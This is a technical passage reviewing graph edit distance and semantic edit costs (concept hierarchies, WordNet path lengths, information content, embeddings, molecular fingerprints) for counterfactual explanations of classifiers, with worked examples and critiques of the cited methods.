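Computing GED exactly is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The difficulty comes from the edges. The edit cost of pairing one man with another depends on which node the man's motorbike is paired with, because the "riding" edge is kept only if an edge also joins the nodes that the man and motorbike are paired with. If the graphs had no edges, an algorithm could calculate the edit cost of each pair of nodes separately. Two graphs with 20 nodes each have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ complete pairings, not counting those that delete nodes.

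Blumenthal outlines a proof by Zeng and colleagues that starts from a problem known to be hard, deciding whether a small graph G occurs inside a larger graph H. Under uniform cost, G occurs inside H exactly when the GED equals the number of extra nodes plus extra edges in H, because insertions alone then turn G into H. A fast method for computing GED would therefore solve that problem quickly too. Because the proof uses uniform cost, the difficulty does not depend on semantic edit costs, and finding the smallest edit count is also NP-hard. Blumenthal adds that GED remains hard to compute even for unlabelled graphs in which no node has more than two edges.

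A guaranteed approximation is no easier to find. Any method that always came within a fixed factor of the true distance would return zero for graphs of identical structure and a positive number for all others. It would therefore solve the graph isomorphism problem, for which Blumenthal knew of no polynomial-time algorithm.

### The assignment shortcut

Practical methods therefore often solve an easier problem first. They build a table with one row for each node of G and one column for each node of H. Each cell holds the price of substituting one node for the other. An extra column holds the deletion prices and an extra row the insertion prices. For Bunke's two graphs with all prices at 1, the table is:

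| | X | X | Y | Z | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Insert | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The next step is to find the lowest-cost assignment that includes every node exactly once. This is called a bipartite assignment problem because it links two separate sets of nodes, and standard algorithms solve it in time that grows with the cube of the number of nodes. *Upper Bounding the Graph Edit Distance Based on Rings and Machine Learning* (2019) also allows a greedy solution, which is faster but may miss the lowest-cost assignment.

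Here the lowest-cost assignment pairs the X nodes with each other and Y with Y, and inserts Z, for a total of 1. The last step adds the cost of the edge edits. Both edges at Y have to change from b to c, and Z needs two new edges, which raises the total to 5. The true GED is 4, from the path that turns Y into Z. The shortcut missed this path because the table compares only node labels. More refined versions add an estimate of the differences in the surrounding edges to each cell, but the estimate can still be wrong.

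The shortcut's answer is always an upper bound on GED, because it is the cost of a real edit path and GED is the minimum cost over all such paths. If edges have no labels and edge edits have zero cost, the assignment is exact. Otherwise the error varies from pair to pair, which can change the order of close candidates. For example, the shortcut gives Bunke's second graph a distance of 5, although its true distance is 4. Suppose another candidate contains a label with a substitution cost of only 0.5 and has a true distance of 4.5, and the shortcut finds its best path. The shortcut then ranks this candidate ahead of Bunke's second graph, although the second graph is closer. Some of the methods that Blumenthal surveys also compute lower bounds. If the upper bound for one candidate is below the lower bound for another, the first is certain to be closer.

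This error enters research on counterfactuals through training data. Dimitriou and colleagues train their retrieval network on "ground truth" distances calculated with a bipartite approximation and hierarchy-based edit costs. A network that reproduced these distances perfectly would also reproduce the approximation's errors, so close agreement with them does not establish that the retrieved graph has the lowest exact GED.

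### Neural estimates with general costs

Even the shortcut is slow when there are many graphs to compare. A collection of 500 graphs contains 124,750 pairs. Neural estimators learn from examples to predict the distance directly, but most of the earlier ones assume that every edit costs the same. Jain and colleagues designed theirs, GraphEdX, around four separate prices. For a given matching of the nodes, the total cost is

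a⁻ × edges deleted + a⁺ × edges added + b⁻ × nodes deleted + b⁺ × nodes added

and GED is the lowest such total over all matchings. GraphEdX represents every node and every pair of nodes as a list of numbers, including pairs with no edge between them. It then learns a soft matching, in which a node can be partly paired with several others, and replaces each of the four counts with a measure of difference between the matched lists. Because every step is continuous, ordinary neural-network training can adjust the whole system. The training distances came from an exact solver.

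Jain and colleagues compared their estimator with nine earlier ones. On Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules, its mean squared error was 0.49 under uniform costs, against 0.72 for the best of the others. Under the unequal costs of 3, 2, 1 and 1, the errors were 1.13 and 1.76. The error of one older method, GMN-Match, rose from 0.80 under uniform costs to 69.2 under unequal costs, even though its input included the costs. GMN-Match represents each graph as a point and uses the straight-line distance between two points as its estimate, which is the same in both directions. When Jain and colleagues replaced that distance with a formula that weights additions and deletions separately, the error fell to 1.59, so most of the failure came from the distance formula.

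A mean squared error of 1.13 means a typical error of about 1.1, roughly the cost of one insertion, so candidates that differ by a single low-cost edit may still be ranked in the wrong order. A neural estimate can also be above or below the true value, so unlike the shortcut's answer, it is not a bound. The four edit costs are fixed before training and depend only on the kind of edit. Jain and colleagues also ran experiments with node substitutions, but these four costs alone cannot make a woman closer to a man than a helmet is.

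Someone still has to choose the edit costs. Bunke observed in the late 1990s that researchers usually set them ad hoc, by intuition, and knew of no automatic way to derive them from examples. *Learning Graph Edit Distance by Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network that learns the costs of inserting and deleting each node to suit the application. The user sets a minimum for these costs. Without one, they could fall towards zero, and deleting a node would cost less than matching it. Solé-Ribalta and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which inserting and deleting nodes and edges all have zero cost. The lowest-cost path is then generally to delete the whole graph and build the other from nothing. Costs learned by a network suit the task it was trained on, and they need not follow what the labels mean to a person.

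## How a concept hierarchy prices an edit

A concept hierarchy makes the cost of an edit depend on what the labels mean. It consists of "is a kind of" links, such as those from cat to mammal and from mammal to animal, and every chain of links ends at one top concept that covers everything. In *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues proposed setting the cost of an edit by counting the links between the old label and the new one. The set-based method extends this scheme to relations, and the graph-based method applies the same costs to scene graphs.

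### Counting links

Both papers use the same small hierarchy of animals as an example. Cat and Dog are under Mammal, Ant is under Insect, and Mammal and Insect are both under Animal, which is directly below the top concept. The cost of substituting one concept for another is the length of the shortest path between them, which may run up or down the links. Replacing Cat with Dog has a cost of 2, because the path goes up to Mammal and down again. Replacing Cat with Ant has a cost of 4, because the path goes through Mammal, Animal and Insect.

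Filandrianos and colleagues treat deleting a concept as replacing it with the top concept, and inserting one as the reverse. More specific concepts therefore cost more to add or remove. Deleting or inserting Cat costs 3, for example, while inserting Animal costs 1.

When every concept has only one parent, a short formula gives all these costs. Let h(A) be the number of links from concept A to the top, and let C be the most specific concept that covers both A and B. Then

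c(A → B) = h(A) + h(B) − 2h(C)

Let h(X) be the number of links between concept X and the top of the hierarchy. Deleting A and inserting B costs h(A) + h(B). Substituting B for A costs 2h(C) less, where C is the closest ancestor that A and B share. Cat and Dog are each three links from the top, and their closest shared ancestor, Mammal, is two links from the top. Substituting Dog for Cat therefore costs 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, while deleting Cat and inserting Dog costs 6.

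When edit costs are path lengths, substituting B for A never costs more than deleting A and inserting B, because the shortest path from A to B cannot be longer than the path through the top concept.

A concept can also have several parents. Filandrianos and colleagues tested their method on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. They built a hierarchy of 324 descriptions by combining shape, size, material and colour, any of which can be blank. Each description is under every description that omits one of its properties, so "grey cube" is under both "grey" and "cube". Recolouring a fully described object costs 2, because the path goes up one link to the description without a colour and down one link to the description with the new colour. Changing both colour and size costs 4. Deleting the object costs at least 4, because the path drops four properties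 one at a time.

Adding an object to a picture therefore has at least as high an edit cost as changing two properties of an existing object. In three randomly selected examples, the method tended to retrieve pictures with the same number of objects as the original. Filandrianos and colleagues attribute this to the cost of insertions and deletions. FACE, an older method that compares pixels, tended to select pictures with many objects. Three examples are too few to measure the size of the effect, but its direction follows from the edit costs.

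For photographs, they used WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. They took pictures from COCO, a collection whose objects are already labeled, and used a program to link each label to its WordNet group.

### When two edits cost less than one

We can add Horse and Cow under Mammal, and WorkerAnt under Ant. The original picture contains a cat and a dog, and the classifier puts two other pictures in the desired class. One shows a worker ant and a dog, and the other shows a horse and a cow.

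| Candidate | Edits | Edit count | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| {WorkerAnt, Dog} | Cat → WorkerAnt | 1 | 5 |
| {Horse, Cow} | Cat → Horse, Dog → Cow | 2 | 4 |

A method that minimises the edit count would retrieve the picture of the ant and the dog, while one that minimises the cost would retrieve the picture of the horse and the cow. Exchanging one mammal for another has a cost of 2, but replacing the cat with a worker ant means crossing from the mammals to the insects and then going down two levels. The choice of measure therefore changes both the picture and the list of changes shown to the person asking for an explanation.

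The two candidates' costs differ by one link. If the annotator had written "ant" instead of "worker ant", the first candidate would cost 4 and the two would tie. No substitution in the original hierarchy costs more than 4, the same as two exchanges between mammals, so the reversal requires either a more specific label or a concept that isn't an animal.

The set-based method retrieves the candidate with the lowest edit cost, which would be the horse and the cow. Filandrianos and colleagues also consider how much the classifier's output changes, so their choice would depend on the classifier's scores too.

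### Different edits at the same cost

Suppose the hierarchy also contains Furniture, directly below the top concept, and Chair under Furniture. The path from Cat to Chair runs through Mammal, Animal, the top concept and Furniture, so the substitution costs 5. Deleting Cat costs 3 and inserting Chair costs 2, also 5 in total. Substitution saves nothing here because the only concept that covers both Cat and Chair is the top one, where h(C) in the formula is 0. The same is true for any two concepts that share only the top concept.

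The explanation can therefore contain one edit or two at the same cost, and this can decide whether count and cost disagree. If a chair replaces the worker ant in the earlier comparison, {Chair, Dog} costs 5 and {Horse, Cow} still costs 4. When the program reports a substitution of Chair for Cat, {Chair, Dog} needs one edit and {Horse, Cow} needs two, so the candidate with fewer edits has the higher cost. When it reports a deletion and an insertion instead, both candidates need two edits and the counts are tied.

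Two lists of edits can also have the same total cost and the same number of edits but give different explanations. Filandrianos and colleagues calculate the distance from {Cat, Insect} to {Animal}. One list turns Cat into Animal, at a cost of 2, and deletes Insect, at a cost of 2. The other deletes Cat, at a cost of 3, and turns Insect into Animal, at a cost of 1. Both lists have two edits and cost 4, but the first replaces Cat and the second removes it. The change from {Cat, Dog} to {Horse, Cow} has a similar tie, because Cat could become either Horse or Cow.

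Software has to pick one of the tied lists, and the choice may not be stable. According to the documentation for the SciPy routine *min_weight_full_bipartite_matching*, the output may vary with the version of SciPy or Python when several solutions are valid. Two researchers using different versions could run the same program on the same pictures and get different explanations.

These ties matter less when researchers combine many explanations. Both papers summarise what tends to change between two classes by giving each concept an importance score. The score is the number of edits that introduce the concept minus the number that remove it, divided by the number of cases. A substitution counts as removing the old concept and introducing the new one, so replacing Cat with Chair affects the scores exactly as deleting Cat and inserting Chair would. Likewise, both lists for {Cat, Insect} remove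 Cat and Insect once each and introduce Animal once. A tie within a pair of pictures therefore cannot change the summary, although a tie between two candidate pictures still can.

### Finding the cheapest edits

The possible pairings can be compared by hand when each set has two concepts, but two sets of ten have more than 3.6 million complete pairings. Filandrianos and colleagues therefore treat the task as a bipartite matching problem. Every concept in the first set is linked to every concept in the second, and each link is weighted by the cost of that substitution. An algorithm then finds the pairing with the lowest total weight. Unlike the assignment shortcut for graph edit distance, this gives the exact minimum, because plain sets of concepts have no edges.

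Before matching, the procedure removes the concepts that the two sets share. This never raises the cost when the costs are path lengths, and it can prevent unnecessary edits. For example, when {Cat, Mammal} changes to {Mammal, Dog}, removing Mammal leaves one edit, Cat to Dog, at a cost of 2. If Mammal stayed in both sets, the algorithm could change Cat to Mammal and Mammal to Dog, which also costs 2 but takes two edits.

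When the two sets differ in size, some concepts in the larger set remain unmatched, because minimum-weight full matching in NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, produces only as many pairs as the smaller set has members, according to the library's documentation. The pseudocode that Filandrianos and colleagues published includes only links between the concepts of the two sets and has no step for unmatched concepts. However, their definition assigns costs to insertions and deletions, and their results include pure insertions, such as adding a child to a bedroom to get the label "playhouse", so their program must have handled unmatched concepts in some way.

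Charging for leftovers after the matching can give the wrong answer. Consider the change from {WorkerAnt, Animal} to {Insect}, with these costs:

| | Replace with Insect | Delete |
|---|---|---|
| WorkerAnt | 2 | 4 |
| Animal | 1 | 1 |

A matching based only on substitution costs turns Animal into Insect, because that costs 1, while turning WorkerAnt into Insect costs 2. WorkerAnt must then be deleted at a cost of 4, for a total of 5. Turning WorkerAnt into Insect and deleting Animal gives the lowest total cost, 3. To find this solution, the algorithm has to account for deletions and substitutions at the same time.

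Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues do this in *V-CECE* by adding a dummy partner for each concept. Pairing an original concept with its dummy means deleting it, and pairing a new concept with its dummy means inserting it. When all the costs are path lengths, it is enough to add copies of the top concept to the smaller set until the sets are the same size. No solution needs both a deletion and an insertion in that case, because a substitution would cost the same or less.

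### Costs set by the user

Path lengths don't measure whether a change is possible or desirable, so the methods in both papers let users adjust the costs. Filandrianos and colleagues allow different weights on the links of the hierarchy. In the basic hierarchy, deleting Animal and replacing Cat with Mammal each cost 1, but they suggest that some applications may need a higher cost for the deletion.

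Raising the weight of the link between Animal and the top concept from 1 to 3 would achieve this, but it would also affect every other path that uses it. Deleting Cat would cost 5 instead of 3, and replacing Cat with Chair would cost 7 instead of 5. Replacing Cat with Dog or Ant would still cost the same. A link has the same weight in both directions, so link weights cannot make changing A into B cost less than changing B into A.

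In *Choose your Data Wisely*, Dervakos and colleagues let the user set the cost of a particular edit instead. In their example, the annotations describe people as young or old. Because people cannot get younger, the user can give the change from Old to Young an infinite cost and leave the change from Young to Old at its ordinary cost.

Giving one substitution an infinite cost may not prevent the change. Suppose Old and Young are both directly below the top concept. Deleting Old costs 1 and inserting Young costs 1, so a program that considers these edits can make the old person young at a total cost of 2. Spanos and colleagues also use infinite costs to exclude impossible edits, but their matching allows every concept to be deleted or inserted, so banning only the substitution would still allow the change. The user would also have to ban deleting Old or inserting Young. That ban would be too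 broad for pictures, where an old person may be absent from the counterfactual. The user wants to rule out the same person becoming younger, but a set of concepts does not record which person each concept describes.

The purpose of the comparison can also determine the costs. *HalCECE* (Lymperaiou, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) uses the scheme to find hallucinations in model-written picture captions, such as mentioned objects that the picture does not show. The edits turn the concepts in the caption into those in the picture. It calculates the insertions but leaves them out of the total cost and offers them as suggestions, because a caption may omit objects for brevity. Under the costs in the small hierarchy, a caption that mentions only a cat would have a total of 0 for a picture of a cat and a dog, while a caption that mentions both would have a total of 3 for a picture of the cat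 alone.

If the program leaves out insertions before the matching, it can choose the wrong edits. Suppose the caption says "cat" and the picture shows an ant. Replacing Cat with Ant costs 4. If insertions were free during the matching, deleting Cat and inserting Ant would cost 3, and the program would report an invented cat and an omitted ant instead of one animal mistaken for another. Excluding insertions from the total after the matching avoids this.

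### Folding relations into concepts

Relations can have their own hierarchy. Suppose "riding" and "pushing" are both directly below "using", which is directly below the most general relation. Replacing "riding" with "pushing" then costs 2, and so does deleting "riding". Dervakos and colleagues calculate these costs with the same shortest-path rule that they use for objects.

A full hierarchy of relations is not always worth building. When Dimitriou and colleagues applied their method to cough recordings, the graphs linked each patient to symptoms and personal characteristics using only a few types of edge. They took the costs of changing a symptom from a medical hierarchy made for the dataset and assigned a high cost to any change to an edge.

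Dervakos and colleagues define an explanation as a list of edits to a graph of objects and relations, so finding the cheapest one means computing graph edit distance exactly. They consider this infeasible for large collections and therefore convert each graph into sets. For every edge, they combine the relation and the object at its far end into a new concept, and add this concept to the label of the object where the edge begins. A picture of a cat eating a fish in water becomes

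{Cat, eating Fish}, {Fish, in Water}, {Water}

This is a set of sets, with one inner set for each object. The outer set describes the whole picture.

Comparing two pictures takes two rounds of matching. In the first round, the algorithm finds the lowest-cost edits between the inner sets of each object in one picture and each object in the other. In the second round, it uses the costs of these edits as weights for pairing the objects. If each picture has ten different inner sets, the first round consists of 100 small matchings and the second of one. If the second picture shows a dog eating a fish in water, the first round finds that turning the cat's inner set into the dog's costs 2. The second round pairs the other objects at no cost, so the total is 2.

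The folded concepts also belong to a hierarchy. In the experiment with drivers and pedestrians, "riding a wheeled vehicle" was the parent of "riding a bicycle" and "riding a motorbike". If both are directly below it, replacing "riding a bicycle" with "riding a motorbike" costs 2, in addition to the cost of changing the vehicle itself.

Folding can therefore charge twice for a single change. Suppose the cat is eating a bird in the water instead of a fish. In a scene graph this is one substitution, because only the label of one node changes. The folded description becomes

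{Cat, eating Bird}, {Bird, in Water}, {Water}

and now two concepts differ, since Fish has become Bird and "eating Fish" has become "eating Bird". If a dog in the picture were also watching the fish, "watching Fish" would have to change as well. Replacing an object thus incurs one charge for the object and usually another for each relation that points to it. One could defend this by saying that a change in what the cat eats is also a change to the cat. But it means that edit counts and costs from folded sets are not directly comparable with those from scene graphs, even when both use the same hierarchy.

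### What folding loses and graphs keep

A folded concept records what kind of object is at the end of an edge, without identifying the particular object. Take again the person on a motorbike in a shop, with another motorbike on the road outside, and compare a second picture in which the person is riding the motorbike on the road and the one in the shop is empty. Both become

{Person, riding Motorbike}, {Motorbike, in Store}, {Motorbike, on Road}, {Store}, {Road}

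The edit cost and edit count for changing one into the other are both 0. If a classifier labels the first person "customer" and the second "driver", the set-based method would find a perfect match in the other class and return it with an empty list of edits.

The scene graphs of these pictures differ because the "riding" edge leads to a different motorbike in each. Moving that edge takes two edits, a deletion and an insertion. With "riding" two links below the most general relation, each edit costs 2 and the total is 4. The explanation would therefore at least show that the person has moved from one motorbike to the other.

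One could also fold the graph two steps deep and create a concept such as "riding a motorbike in a store". This would separate the two pictures, but the number of compound concepts would grow, and a change to the store would also affect the descriptions of the motorbike and the person. Two motorbikes in the same store would still have the same description unless some further detail distinguished them.

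Comparing relations without their objects loses even more. Lymperaiou and colleagues discuss a caption that puts a dog on a man's lap, when the picture shows a laptop on his lap and the dog next to him. Comparing only the relations shows just that "next to" is missing from the caption. They therefore edit whole triples, each consisting of two objects and the relation between them. To correct the caption, they replace "dog on lap" with "laptop on lap" and insert "dog next to man". The first edit identifies the caption's main mistake.

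The graph-based method of Dimitriou and colleagues keeps the WordNet path lengths as edit costs but restores the edges between particular nodes. This brings back the graph edits that the set-based method started from. The drawback is that the method has to approximate the distance.

The examples show what folding loses, but there is little evidence of how often the loss matters. Dimitriou and colleagues compared the two methods numerically on bird photographs and on everyday scenes. There, the set-based method used only concepts and no folded relations, so any advantage the graphs showed was over plain sets of objects. The experiment with drivers and pedestrians did include folded relations, and the two methods largely agreed. Neither paper reports how many real pictures have different scene graphs but identical folded descriptions, the figure needed to decide whether the extra computation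 is worthwhile.

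## Where hierarchy prices go wrong and what can replace them

Counting links gives a sensible edit cost only if every link covers about the same difference in meaning. Resnik objected in *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (1995) that this is not true of real hierarchies. In WordNet, one link joins "rabbit ears" to "television antenna", a small step, and another joins "phytoplankton" to "living thing", a very large one. Some branches, such as those for animals and plants, also contain many more intermediate classes than others.

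### Links of unequal length

The number of links between two words in a hierarchy can be a poor guide to how similar people find them. Miller and Charles asked 38 students to rate the similarity of 30 pairs of nouns from 0 to 4, and *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (Resnik, 2011) lists the ratings beside scores based on path length. Bird and crane are three links apart, and so are monk and slave, but the students gave the first pair 2.97 and the second 0.55. Path length can also rank pairs in the opposite order from the students. Furnace and stove are seven links apart and were rated 3.11, while lad and wizard are four links apart and were rated 0.42. An edit cost based on path length would therefore treat changing "lad" to "wizard" as a smaller edit than changing "furnace" to "stove".

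The length of a path also depends on how finely the hierarchy divides its subject. Replacing a cat with a dog has an edit cost of 2 in the small hierarchy of the previous section. NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, which documents a Python toolkit for language processing, gives the pair a path similarity of 0.2. Path similarity is 1/(number of links + 1), so this path has four links and the edit cost doubles. Doubling every edit cost would leave the ranking of candidates unchanged, but an extra class lengthens only the paths that pass through it, which can change the ranking.

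A single link can have a large effect on the edit cost of a deletion. NLTK lists two routes from "dog" to the top of WordNet, one with 13 links through canine, carnivore and mammal, and one with 8 through "domestic animal". Deleting a dog therefore has an edit cost of 8, but it would be 13 if WordNet did not also class dogs as domestic animals.

An annotator's choice of label can also change the edit cost. WordNet lists corgi directly under dog, so if one annotator writes "dog" and another writes "corgi" for the same animal in two pictures, the method assigns a cost of 1 to a change that never happened. Replacing the animal with a cat has a cost of 4 if it is labelled "dog" and 5 if it is labelled "corgi".

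### One price for every task

Dalmatian is also directly under dog, so replacing a corgi with a dalmatian has an edit cost of 2. That low cost seems right for a classifier that separates indoor from outdoor scenes, but for one that identifies breeds, the same edit is the whole difference between two classes.

Filandrianos and colleagues built a case of this kind with their computer-generated shapes. In one class, every large cube in the training pictures was grey. Their network reached 99% accuracy on pictures that shared this regularity, but in test pictures where the cubes had random colours, its F1 score for that class, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.27. Recolouring a cube from grey to red has an edit cost of 2, and so does recolouring it from blue to red, although only the first edit removes the colour the network had learned to associate with the class.

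In their experiment with photographs, the explanations for turning other rooms into a "computer room" very often added people but never laptops or computers. The researchers suspected a bug, then found that most of the pictures with this label showed people working in rooms that looked like laboratories, with no visible computers. No one could have predicted this from WordNet. The pattern appeared in the explanations because the method retrieves pictures that the classifier has already labelled.

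Fixed edit costs are defensible because the classifier's decision already determines which pictures qualify as counterfactuals, so the cost only has to measure how much the scene has changed. This defence fails when readers take a high cost as a sign that an edit mattered to the decision.

Resnik suggested a way to make similarity depend on context. His formula adds up the contributions of all the classes that cover both words, rather than using only one, and weights each class by its relevance. The weight of "narcotic" might be low in general usage and high in a newspaper article about drug dealers. The user still has to supply the weights, which for a counterfactual means deciding beforehand what the task is about.

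### Objects against relations

The total cost of an explanation combines edits to nodes with edits to edges, so it contains an exchange rate between the two:

total = cost of node edits + λ × cost of edge edits

Leaving λ out is the same as setting it to 1. In the previous section, deleting "riding" cost 2, a quarter of the cost of deleting a dog in WordNet. That ratio comes from the depths of two hierarchies that different people may have made for different purposes. Suppose one candidate changes "riding" to "pushing", at a cost of 2, and another changes a dog into a cat, at a cost of 4. The first is closer only if λ is below 2. For the pictures of drivers and pedestrians, where the relation decides the class, λ = 1 would give the decisive edit a low cost.

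Explanations of molecules involve the same choice. He, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks with Large Language Models*, measure the distance between a molecule and its counterfactual as

r = r(connections) + r(atoms) + r(bond types)

They call this a weighted sum, but the formula has no separate weights, so how much each term counts relative to the others depends on how they scale it. A chemist who considers a change of atom more serious than a change of bond would have to rescale the terms.

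### When the labels are wrong

Hierarchy prices give some annotation errors more weight than others. If two pictures both contain a dog and an annotator overlooks it in one of them, the edit cost rises by 8, the price of adding or removing a dog. If the annotator mistakes the dog for a cat, the edit cost rises by 4. Under uniform cost, each error adds 1. A search based on hierarchy prices may therefore favour pictures with similar gaps in their annotations over pictures with similar contents.

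Linking labels to WordNet automatically also introduces errors, because many words have several senses. NLTK lists eight for "dog", including a sausage, a support for logs in a fireplace and the verb "chase". If a program links a construction crane to the bird sense of "crane", replacing a bird with the machine has an edit cost of only three links.

Filandrianos and colleagues call the need for annotated data an apparent drawback of their framework and propose either automatic annotation or careful annotation by experts. They did not measure how annotation errors affect the explanations. Zhang and colleagues measured a related effect in their method, WSAE-Net, which needs an outline of the animal in each picture. For 30 bird photographs with complex scenes and poor automatic outlines, ResNet-50's decisions flipped after an average of 3.1 swaps, compared with 2.8 when the outlines were drawn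 by hand. The sample is small, and an outline is a much simpler annotation than a scene graph.

### Replacing links with information content

Resnik's alternative measures how specific a class is by how rarely it occurs in text. Let p(c) be the share of nouns in a large collection of text that belong to class c or to any class below it. An occurrence of "dime" thus also counts as an occurrence of "coin". The information content of the class is

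IC(c) = −log p(c)

A rare class has high information content, and a top concept that covers everything has an information content of 0. Resnik defines the similarity of two concepts as the information content of the most informative class that covers both.

Two later measures also use the information content of the concepts themselves. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition of Similarity*, Lin derives a ratio from assumptions about similarity. In *Semantic Similarity Based on Corpus Statistics and Lexical Taxonomy*, Jiang and Conrath give a distance with the same form as the path-length formula in the previous section, but with information content in place of the number of links to the top.

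Lin gives the example of hill and coast, which Pinkal (2009) reproduces in teaching slides. Hill is under "natural elevation", coast is under "shore", and both classes are under "geological formation". The probabilities are 0.0000189 for hill, 0.0000216 for coast and 0.00176 for geological formation. With natural logarithms, their information contents are 10.88, 10.74 and 6.34. In the table, A and B are the two concepts and C is the class that covers both.

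| Measure | Formula | Hill and coast |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | links from A to C + links from B to C | 4 |
| Resnik, similarity | IC(C) | 6.34 |
| Lin, similarity | 2 IC(C) / (IC(A) + IC(B)) | 0.59 |
| Jiang and Conrath, distance | IC(A) + IC(B) − 2 IC(C) | 8.93 |

If we remove the class "shore" and place coast directly under geological formation, the path shrinks from 4 to 3, but Jiang and Conrath's distance stays at 8.93. They define the length of a link as the difference in information content between its two ends, so two consecutive links add up to the same length as one link that replaces them. The simple formula in the table therefore answers the complaint about extra classes. Their general formula can also adjust each link for its depth and number of neighbours, and with those adjustments an extra class may change the total.

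Finer labels still raise the edit cost. If an annotator writes "natural elevation" instead of "hill", the path length falls to 3 and Jiang and Conrath's distance falls to 7.15. Resnik's similarity stays at 6.34 because it depends only on the covering class. This also makes it coarse, and Jiang and Conrath point out that it gives the same value for a bicycle and a fork as for a bicycle and tableware in general.

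Dog and cat are four links apart, as are hill and coast. Their Jiang–Conrath distance is 2.2, converted from the inverse that NLTK reports, using word counts from the Brown Corpus, a million words of American English. Two edits that span the same number of links can therefore differ by a factor of about four in information content, though this comparison is rough because the counts for hill and coast come from a different source. With counts from the Book of Genesis, the distance between dog and cat rises to 3.5, so the choice of text alone can change the distance by more than half.

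Frequency in text also has little to do with importance in a picture. If deleting an object means replacing it with the top concept, the edit cost is the object's full information content. That would be about 2 at most for a figure labelled only "person", by Resnik's counts, and nearly 11 for a hill, by Lin's. Removing a person would be among the lowest-cost edits to a photograph because writers mention people so often.

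### What the ratings can settle

Most of the evidence for information content comes from comparisons with ratings that Miller and Charles collected from students. On the 28 pairs that Resnik could score, his measure had a correlation of 0.79 with those ratings, compared with 0.66 for path length. When other people repeated the rating task, their ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the students'. Jiang and Conrath report 0.83 for their distance measure, and Lin reports the same figure for his similarity measure.

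Link counts do better in other forms. Resnik found that Leacock and Chodorow's measure, which uses the logarithm of the path length, outperformed information content on this test, though information content did better on a larger set of nouns. In Lin's comparison, Wu and Palmer's measure, which uses only link counts but accounts for depth, scored 0.80, the same as Resnik's. Much of the weakness may therefore come from using the raw number of links. In *Evaluating WordNet-based Measures of Lexical Semantic Relatedness*, Budanitsky and Hirst compared five measures on a practical task, detecting and correcting misspellings that form real words, and Jiang and Conrath's distance did best.

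None of these correlations shows that the costs of individual edits can be added up. Adding a constant to every cost leaves a correlation unchanged but can change the ranking of explanations. In the previous section, replacing a cat with a worker ant cost 5, and two exchanges between mammals cost 4 together. If we add 2 to every substitution, the single edit costs 7 and the pair costs 8, so the order reverses. Both sets of costs would correlate equally well with the students' judgments. To choose between them, researchers would have to ask people to compare whole sets of changes.

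### Embeddings, learned costs and fingerprints

Word embeddings avoid the hierarchy altogether. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which the word appears. For words with lists u and v, a common price is

cost = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The only input is a collection of text, so the method can also price labels that are missing from WordNet. However, words that occur in similar contexts need not have similar meanings. Lin tested an early relative of this approach, comparing nouns by their grammatical contexts in 22 million words of newspaper text. "Austerity" turned out to be the closest neighbour of "stimulus", and "captive" the closest neighbour of "westerner", because 55% of the westerners in the text were captives. Budanitsky and Hirst likewise argue that similar patterns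 of use are not an adequate substitute for related meanings.

Cosine distance can also violate the triangle inequality, which some retrieval methods rely on. If three word vectors lie at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance from the first to the second and from the second to the third is 0.29 each, but the distance from the first to the third is 1, which is more than the sum of the other two.

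Another option is to learn the costs from examples. A program could look for the edit costs θ that minimise

Σ (GED_θ(G, H) − t)²

where t is the desired distance for each pair of graphs in the training set. The input is a set of pairs for which someone has supplied that distance, and the result depends on who supplied it. Human judgements would bring the prices closer to human meaning, but the version of WordNet that Resnik used has about 50,000 concepts, so most pairs would have no rating. A model's classes are easier to obtain. However, training that pushes different classes apart would tend to make the edits that separate them expensive, and a search for the cheapest counterfactual would then favour whatever route around them the classifier allows.

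For molecules, chemists can compare fingerprints. A Morgan fingerprint is a list of bits that records which arrangements of neighbouring atoms occur in a molecule. The usual distance, based on Tanimoto similarity, is

distance = 1 − (bits set in both) / (bits set in either)

If two molecules' fingerprints have 20 bits set each and share 15, the distance is 1 − 15/25 = 0.4. This distance depends only on molecular structure, so molecules with similar fingerprints may still behave differently. Different molecules can also have the same fingerprint.

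*MPGE* (Sarvmaili, October 2026) uses fingerprints alongside a plain count. It explains a classifier's decision about a molecule partly through a counterfactual and partly through an "exemplar", a changed molecule that keeps the decision. One version of the method cuts molecules into fragments and accepts only those that pass a basic chemical check. The check matters because a small edit can flip a decision by creating a chemically unstable molecule, as He and colleagues illustrate. The edit cost is the number of cutting steps. The search for a counterfactual minimises that number, then the number of non-hydrogen atoms removed, and uses fingerprint similarity only to break remaining ties. The search for an exemplar does the opposite and looks for the largest fingerprint distance.

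On a test of whether molecules can pass from the blood into the brain, the successful counterfactuals removed 3.2 atoms on average and had a similarity of 0.62 to the original. The exemplars removed 6.6 atoms and had a similarity of 0.35. Large changes thus often left the decision unchanged. However, the search selected these changes for their size, and the averages don't show how typical they are. The search found a counterfactual in only 27% of attempts.

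Sarvmaili requires every edit to have a positive cost, so the method cannot return the original molecule as its own exemplar. Sarvmaili adds that neither this rule nor the limit on edits guarantees that a change means anything to an expert. A fingerprint distance of 0.4 or a path length of 4 does not guarantee this either, since a chemist or a doctor may classify changes differently from the people who designed the measure.

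### Weights taken from the model

WSAE-Net, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2025, takes its weights from the classifier. An attribution map estimates how much each cell of the picture contributes to the present decision. The weight of a cell is

weight = attribution × mask

where the mask is 1 on the animal and 0 on the background. The method ranks the cells by weight, keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for half of the total (after a rescaling that makes the weights sum to one), and tries to swap those. Each swap still counts as one edit. The weights determine which edits the search considers, whereas semantic costs determine how much each edit adds to the total.

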